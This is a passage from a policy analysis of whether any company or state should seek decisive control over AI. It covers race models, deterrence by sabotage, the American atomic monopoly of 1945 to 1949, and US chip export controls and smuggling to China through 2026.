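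Ngo argues that outsiders can't see anyone's motives and that people who want power often have good arguments for why they should have it, so the public judges a policy partly by who gains from it. His examples of backlash include criticism of companies that keep their models secret, criticism of billionaires who pay for safety work, and a movement to speed up AI and make it open-source. This last kind of backlash harms a strategy of control because every strong open model shortens the leader's lead. Amodei similarly writes that when Anthropic asks for regulation, people accuse it of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules for its own benefit.

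Ngo expects the struggle for control of AI to get harder as more people realise that such control is a form of power, because people who are very good at winning power struggles will join in. He wants safety advocates to inform the public, support checks on concentrated power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI. Above all, he warns advocates against thinking that it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome, because people who think this way try to control others, meet resistance, become more worried and seek more control.

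One reader later called the essay basically irrelevant. The reader argued that AI safety will become partisan in the United States as soon as it becomes prominent, however cooperatively its advocates behave, and that only electoral reform would change that. So, in this reader's view, advocates have to accept some polarisation to get enough attention to pass laws. Another reader suggested that advocates should simply get better at winning power struggles.

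The argument about polarisation weakens Ngo's advice more than his diagnosis. If a political fight is coming anyway, advocates gain less by avoiding the appearance of seeking power. But a partisan fight over AI rules is a much smaller problem than a rival believing that a company or country is about to dominate it, and cooperative behaviour may still help to prevent that belief.

### Who restrains the winner?

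In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and particularly to trusting the head of the company currently in the lead. When he wrote, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. It has since gone public, and Parekh puts its value at about $1.2 trillion. Investors who bought shares expecting growth may object the next time the company wants to give up part of its lead.

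Karpf's objection is a little unfair to Amodei, who has asked for legislation and outside evaluators as well as trust. But it is much stronger against a company with a decisive advantage. A law restrains a company only while the government that enforces it is stronger than the company. If the company's AI could overpower governments, the company's good behaviour would depend on its staff, its owners and the AI itself.

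A government that won decisive control would be more accountable in some ways, at least if it were a democracy with independent courts and regular elections. Yet its voters would be a small minority of the people it could control. About 96 per cent of the world's population, for example, lives outside the United States and has no vote there. A coalition of democracies would represent more people, but still far from everyone. Democratic governments also change, and a later one could inherit power that voters had entrusted to its predecessor.

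A country's promise to give up decisive control after gaining it would be hard to believe, because nobody could then enforce the promise. Other countries would have to obtain safeguards while they could still bargain for them. For instance, several governments might share control of the computers that run the strongest model, so that none could use it alone. They would then have to negotiate much as they would over a treaty, although with fewer parties.

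## How do rivals respond when one side seeks decisive control?

Rivals that expect to be dominated can cut corners to catch up, steal the leader's work, attack its data centres or try to negotiate. A leader that works out how much time it can spare usually assumes instead that they will carry on as before.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a simple model of cutting corners. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

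c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

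Two teams with µ = 1 and an enmity of 1 are racing, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team lowers its safety, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, so it loses 0.01 × ½. The gain and loss are equal when s = ½, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With an enmity of 0.5, the difference in value between winning and losing is half as large. Neither team then gains by cutting safety, so both choose complete safety.

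The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from the model's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. Extra teams make it more dangerous, except that they can help when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

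When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team only needs to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent if the lead is 0.3 and 10 per cent if it is 0.9.

This partly supports people who favour decisive control, since a team with a large enough lead can be careful and still stay ahead. But teams in the model get their leads by chance, whereas a team that openly tries to dominate the others may increase their enmity. If that enmity doubles, the leader needs twice the lead to be as safe as before.

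The model leaves out a great deal, including negotiation, inspection and sabotage between teams. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although in practice some safety work also improves the product. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams. They see some value in secrecy too, but note that it can make trust harder to build. An agreement to slow down has the same difficulty, because the parties must learn enough about each other to check compliance, and may learn in the process how close the race is.

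### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who wants the United States to race to superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every mental task, must hold two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the likely winner.

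Rivals might start a war to stop the project before it succeeds. A superintelligence that could disable their nuclear forces would leave them at its owner's mercy, so they might attack data centres and chip factories while they still could, and gamble that the fighting would stay limited. Rivals would not be racing unless they understood this danger, so ignorance would not keep them from attacking. The project would be hard to hide because rivals can watch construction, electricity use and the movements of researchers. Rivals might hold back if they expected to win the race themselves, but a race that close would leave nobody time for safety. Good security would give rivals more reason to attack, because they could not steal the leader's research.

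A state that avoided war might still lose control of its AI, since progress fast enough to make a lead decisive leaves little time for safety work. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, and American democracy might not survive a victory meant to protect it.

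Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, a state gets 10p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent.

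This is why they think even imperfect verification could support an agreement. The result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10, though. If it were worth only 4, a state would have to be more than 33 per cent sure that its rival would show restraint.

They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to recognise, because it would need enormous data centres and be separate from the civilian economy. Satellites can see the data centres, but the companies closest to building such a system sell their models to businesses everywhere, so inspectors might struggle to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary product.

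### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. They expect that if one major power tried to turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, its rivals would threaten to wreck its project, and it would threaten theirs in return. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would rely on covert sabotage and cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. A government that expected its rivals to wreck a bid for superintelligence would have little reason to make one.

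Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think this idea deserves study but see several weaknesses. Better chips and algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed to train a given model, so sabotage could delay dangerous AI but not prevent it forever. Developers would also improve their defences. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at the wrong building because it misjudged what was happening inside. Deterrence also fails if a government doesn't realise that its rivals are ready to attack.

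Replying to critics of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the standoff would need stabilising measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence or a race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war. A standoff would at least give researchers and governments more time, which they could use to negotiate something safer.

### If only one side holds back

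The usual reply to these arguments is that a country which holds back alone hands the lead to its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example of how a government might reason, American leaders believe there is a 10 per cent chance they would lose control of a superintelligence they built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. They consider a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of their own. A government concerned with its own survival would therefore build the superintelligence.

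However, the 10 per cent covers only loss of control. If building the system carried a separate 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and holding back would be safer. The 20 per cent isn't fixed, because China's decision depends partly on what it expects the United States to do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main answer is that a country that races persuades its rivals that they must race too, so the belief that a race is inevitable can make it so. In 2025, they thought no real race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many leading models. They do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

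They set out the choice in a series of payoff tables. Each country gets 3 if neither races. At first, a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, while both get 2 if both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because haste makes disaster more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, for example, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next replaces it. Tests also lose much of their value if a developer that finds a danger can't risk stopping.

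Finally, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense that racing is no longer better in every case. With these numbers, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race.

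Their argument holds only if racing alone is worth less than 3, and they give reasons to think it is. A country that races alone can still lose control of its AI, and it misses the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research. So the dispute depends largely on how dangerous it is to race alone. A government will probably see a prisoner's dilemma if it is confident it can control its own AI, and a trust dilemma if it is not.

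### Would the winner really dominate?

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even AI with human-level abilities in every area would win a war between great powers. In his view, a brilliant strategist cannot remove chance from war, so an AI might find the best gamble available and still lose. Germany defeated France in 1940 with a daring attack through the Ardennes, but the Allies could have surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner.

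Enemies also adapt to new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jamming and nets. Weisiger thinks an AI-equipped army would constantly lose machines, so its operations would be limited by how fast its factories could replace them. As long as a country can hide some of its nuclear missiles, an attacker has to accept that one might get through. Even a clear military victory may not bring political control, as the United States discovered in Afghanistan and Iraq.

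These are good reasons to doubt that a modest lead would be decisive. They are less convincing for the systems that advocates of decisive control have in mind, which might invent weapons nobody has thought of. Weisiger admits that nobody can predict exactly what those would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country with very advanced AI might dominate one with today's AI, but not a rival only slightly behind. The leader would need a very large lead, and rivals could reduce it by stealing the leader's models.

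If governments accepted Weisiger's view, they would have less reason to race or to attack one another. But a government that mistakenly fears its rival will gain a decisive advantage may still start a war to prevent it.

### The American atomic monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, which makes this period the closest historical test of these arguments. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies it for lessons about technologies such as AI.

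The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it sounds. At the end of 1947, more than two years after Hiroshima, the United States had only 13 atomic bombs and had trouble assembling and delivering them. It had 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949, the year its monopoly ended. The Soviet army kept 175 divisions after the war and could probably have overrun much of Europe. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would strengthen his position with the Soviet Union. By December 1945 he had found that it did not, and came round to the idea of international control.

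American officials then seriously considered giving up the monopoly. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, produced a detailed plan. The committee's expert advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not stop a country from cheating. They proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so none would have a head start if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process, but the plan set no date for ending American bomb production.

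President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to represent the United States in the negotiations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he made the plan tougher. Under his version, countries could not use their Security Council veto to escape punishment, which might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up little until later. Williams (2005) quotes Baruch's opening speech of 14 June 1946, in which he offered the world "a choice between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead.

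Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, saw why the Soviet Union would object. He said its only bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. In his view, Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic bombs, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would have disarmed first and had little protection against cheating. Historians believe the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained,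 which amounted to a veto.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Soviet leaders had good reasons to distrust the plan. Inspectors might find Soviet bomb programme sites, which American aircraft could then attack. The United States and its allies also dominated the United Nations, so a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected the new agency to be effectively American. Soviet leaders would probably have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a mortal threat.

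But a fairer offer might have failed too. After Hiroshima, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's early death or much less conflict over Europe, might have made an agreement possible.

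The monopoly also made Americans less interested in a deal. Many officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power and expected to be the only ones who had it for years. One war plan was based on the monopoly probably lasting until 1956. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science advisers, had been far more realistic, warning in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

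### The war the United States did not start

Others besides Bertrand Russell wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ran out. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

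The American government had practical reasons for refusing to start a war with the Soviet Union. It did not know where many of the Soviet plants were, and it had too few bombs to be sure of destroying them. American planners expected that a war would kill millions of Soviet citizens and at least hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries. Soviet troops would probably occupy Europe for a year or more. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Some officials also thought that starting a war would betray American principles, and many believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without one.

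American ignorance of Soviet progress may have helped to keep the peace. Because American officials were sure of their lead, they felt little urgency to protect it, and many opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good intelligence about that progress could have triggered a war. In the race model, too, the danger is lowest when nobody knows how far anyone has got.

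### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test, and surprised most American planners. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. It also had help from spies, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and from a published official American account of the bomb project. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of the account in Russian. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to mark out what could safely be made public. He wrongly believed that the book would be of little use to the Soviet Union.

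Members of Congress began to discuss preventive war openly only after the Soviet test, when an attack had already become more dangerous. The United States instead built the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union soon had one too.

The monopoly expired without giving the United States lasting control. It did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept American terms, and it seems to have encouraged the Soviet programme. The United States also could not convince the Soviets that it would give up its own bombs at the end of the process, especially as it wanted to inspect Soviet resources first. Still, by not attacking, the United States avoided a war that would probably have killed millions of people.

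The case is a poor test of whether a decisive advantage would work, because the United States never clearly had one. It also doesn't show whether an ultimatum would have succeeded, since nobody delivered one. It provides little evidence about sabotage by rivals, because the Soviet Union had no realistic chance of bombing American atomic plants and the bomb already existed when the monopoly began. The calls for a preventive attack came mainly from the leading country, whereas Katzke and Futerman worry about attacks by the country that is behind.

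Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, that one large shock could have changed its outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They also point out that more bombs add little once a country can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, while AI has no obvious limit like this. AI may also help its owner build better AI, whereas an atomic bomb could not help build the next one. A lead in AI might therefore grow over a period like the four years that the American nuclear monopoly lasted.

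## Can control of computer chips hold rivals back?

People who want to hold rivals back have focused on the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022. These restrictions have lasted longer and affected more trade than any other attempt at decisive control over AI.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

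*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects that suppliers can withhold, whereas almost anyone can copy an algorithm. Officials can count chips and work out how much computing the chips can do. And a few companies dominate the hardest stages of production, so a government has to supervise only those companies.

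The same work lists several ways control could fail. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given model, and some dangerous specialised models need few chips anyway. Buyers can also smuggle chips, find loopholes or build a separate supply chain, and China has tried all three.

A company, usually Nvidia, designs the processor. A factory then prints it on silicon using lithography machines. Another company makes high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. To compare chips of different strengths, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip first sold in 2022) that could do as many calculations per second. Most of the figures in this table come from Epoch AI.

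| Stage | Who dominates it | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines | Unlikely to have its own until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre | SMIC fits about 113 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it | CXMT is about two generations behind |
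| Chip design | Nvidia's output this year equals about 23 million H100s | Huawei's equals about 880,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and each is rated at roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so together they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

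### Watching a hub and closing it

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub in a global network. It can collect information from whatever passes through (the panopticon effect), or it can cut an adversary off (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, stresses that the state's aim is a bargaining advantage. A government that cuts a rival off completely has nothing left to threaten it with, so it may do better to keep some trade going.

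The United States long relied on cutting off China's access to chips and collected surprisingly little information. Officials could refuse a licence to export a chip, but they often didn't know who was using chips that had gone elsewhere. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, to identify their customers, but the rule never took effect. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that none of the four major American cloud companies would say, when asked, how much of their computing power served Chinese firms.

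### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 US export rule restricted chips according to how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia easily got around it by slowing the connections between chips while leaving the speed of calculation almost unchanged. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the United States banned both in October 2023.

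Nvidia next designed the H20, which calculates only about 15 per cent as fast as its H200 but has very fast memory. By April 2025 Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s in China. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but this measure undervalues them because running a trained model for users depends heavily on how quickly memory can supply data. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

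The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a deal over Chinese magnets. In December 2025 President Trump went further and let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, had refused almost all such sales but began to judge them case by case in January 2026. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve them faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

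The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the bureau approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the American government lists as Chinese military companies. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would roughly equal the computing power of Huawei's whole output for 2026.

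Few of the AI chips approved for sale to China seem to have arrived. The records list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Part of the delay came from the Chinese government, which had started requiring import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries only in August. Both had to keep most of their permitted chips outside mainland China. The United States gains little leverage from supplying chips when the Chinese government wants its companies to buy fewer of them.

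In mid-November 2026, the United States tightened its chip controls again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the licences.

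### Smuggling and enforcement

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because nobody can count the smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The middle figure would be roughly a third of the country's computing power, and more than Chinese companies had bought legally. Customs records suggest that one smuggling route may run through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

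ChinaTalk's estimate shows how much these figures depend on the latest news. Its simulation put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100-equivalents, but the estimate rose to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed in June, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to a statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). By then Megaspeed was a very large customer. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that its contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware came to $13.3 billion. In December 2026 prosecutors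 were still gathering evidence and were treating Nvidia as a witness, not a suspect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that his company had obeyed the law and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (ABC News, *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026).

The two departments say they have charged seventeen people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But politics has also held enforcement back. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the new rule on rented chips, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super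 Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk added up every source of Chinese computing power it could find.

| Source | Best estimate, in H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
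| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had produced. A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need for the work they do, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement gives the figure only limited support, because the second method involves a lot of guesswork and its author admits that both figures could be wrong by similar amounts.

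More than a third of the total is rented, and the controls barely restricted renting until November 2026. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. One reader replied that distance should not matter much for training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about distance, since most of the data in training moves between chips in the same building.

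The effect of the controls depends on how many chips China would have bought without them. If Chinese companies had bought a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have gained 2.3 million H100-equivalents that year, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's total from all sources. The controls have very probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power, although the Chinese government might have limited imports anyway to protect its own chipmakers.

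### Why model quality has suffered less

China's best models are only months behind the American ones, a much smaller gap than might be expected from the difference in chips. One reason is that a developer only needs enough chips for its best model, whatever share of the world's supply that is. American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They therefore probably need fewer chips for paying users and can spare a larger share for research.

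Developers who follow can also use fewer resources by learning from the leaders' published research or training on their models' outputs. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to be efficient. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which scored close to the best American models on many tests, on only 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to get round the first rule, so the episode is evidence of both skilful engineering and a badly drafted control.

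Controls on new chips also take time to have an effect, because older chips keep working. Epoch AI expects the performance gap between a single Huawei chip and a single Nvidia chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027. Chinese developers will therefore find it harder to keep up if frontier models continue to need more computing power.

The chip shortage may limit how many copies of a model China can run more than it limits how good China's best model is. Today, running fewer copies mainly means serving fewer customers. But if AI systems come to do most AI research, a country that can run ten times as many of them might pull ahead quickly. The chip controls would then have their largest effect during the period that advocates of decisive control care about most.

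### Chinese chips and the shortage of memory

China's main response to chip controls is to make its own chips. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites Financial Times figures showing that Huawei's AI chip sales were set to rise by at least 60 per cent in 2026, which would give it the largest share of the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reports that Chinese chips now compete seriously for running models, though not yet for training them.

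But Huawei's growth has depended partly on foreign components. Its leading chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, after which Chinese memory production will limit its output.

Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives a gap of about 100 times, so in 2028 Huawei would still produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia if it relied on Chinese memory. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied, it would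 reach about 11 per cent.

These are forecasts, and a breakthrough in Chinese lithography could prove them wrong. Huawei is also trying to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. So far this has not closed the gap at the largest scale. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

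### China's own chokepoint

China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and many other machines. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. It announced much wider controls in October, then suspended the wider controls after Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in South Korea. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports that China renewed the suspension in November 2026 for only two months.

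AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level that month, and that the truce expires on 10 January 2027. A former Chinese official quoted there said China had learned to keep its promises "step by step". This is the bargaining Drezner describes. By releasing some metals and holding back others, China keeps a threat it can use if the United States tightens its chip rules again.

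The threat seems to have worked at least once, if Lutnick was right that magnets were part of the reason the United States let Nvidia sell the H20 again. But China's chokepoint is probably easier to get around than ASML's. Other countries have rare earth deposits and could refine more within some years, though this would mean higher costs and more pollution. They have a reason to start now that China has used its chokepoint.

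### Time bought and time lost

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, regards computing power as America's biggest advantage in AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he warns that selling advanced chips to China could help Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into factories and machines. But he does not think the chip advantage will produce a decisive American victory, and expects each country to lead in different parts of AI. On this view, chip controls would help preserve an American advantage during a long competition. Kahl also wants the United States to work with China on the risks they share.

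Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei chips they would otherwise have ignored, and that Huawei can spend the income on developing better ones. This is plausible, and Huawei's sales support it. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its progress since then has not been fast enough to replace the foreign chips it lost. For now, the controls seem to have slowed China more than they have helped it. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips without foreign machines, because the United States would then permanently lose its leverage.

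The effect on cooperation is harder to judge. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, days after the new rule appeared, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chip controls did not prevent those talks. But China has promised to retaliate against new curbs, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think such curbs will test the détente. Nobody can tell whether China would have offered more without the controls. Still, lost goodwill could cancel the benefit of a longer lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, if the teams know each other's capabilities, doubling both the American lead and the enmity would make the race no safer.

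### How long a chokepoint lasts

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies limited sales of technology to communist countries. It operated from about 1950 until March 1994, and its members eventually included Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They agreed by consensus on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods, and each government enforced them through its own export licences.

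CoCom's controls did not stop every restricted sale. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sale became public only in 1987. Members also disagreed about how strict the controls should be. During the Korean War they limited exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 and others followed.

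Soviet computers stayed years behind even though Soviet engineers copied IBM's designs from the late 1960s. The controls and central planning probably both contributed, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Western companies also kept improving their products, so a copied computer was often out of date by the time a Soviet factory could make it. The same could happen to Huawei, whose most powerful chip in 2026 does about half as many calculations per second as an Nvidia chip from 2022.

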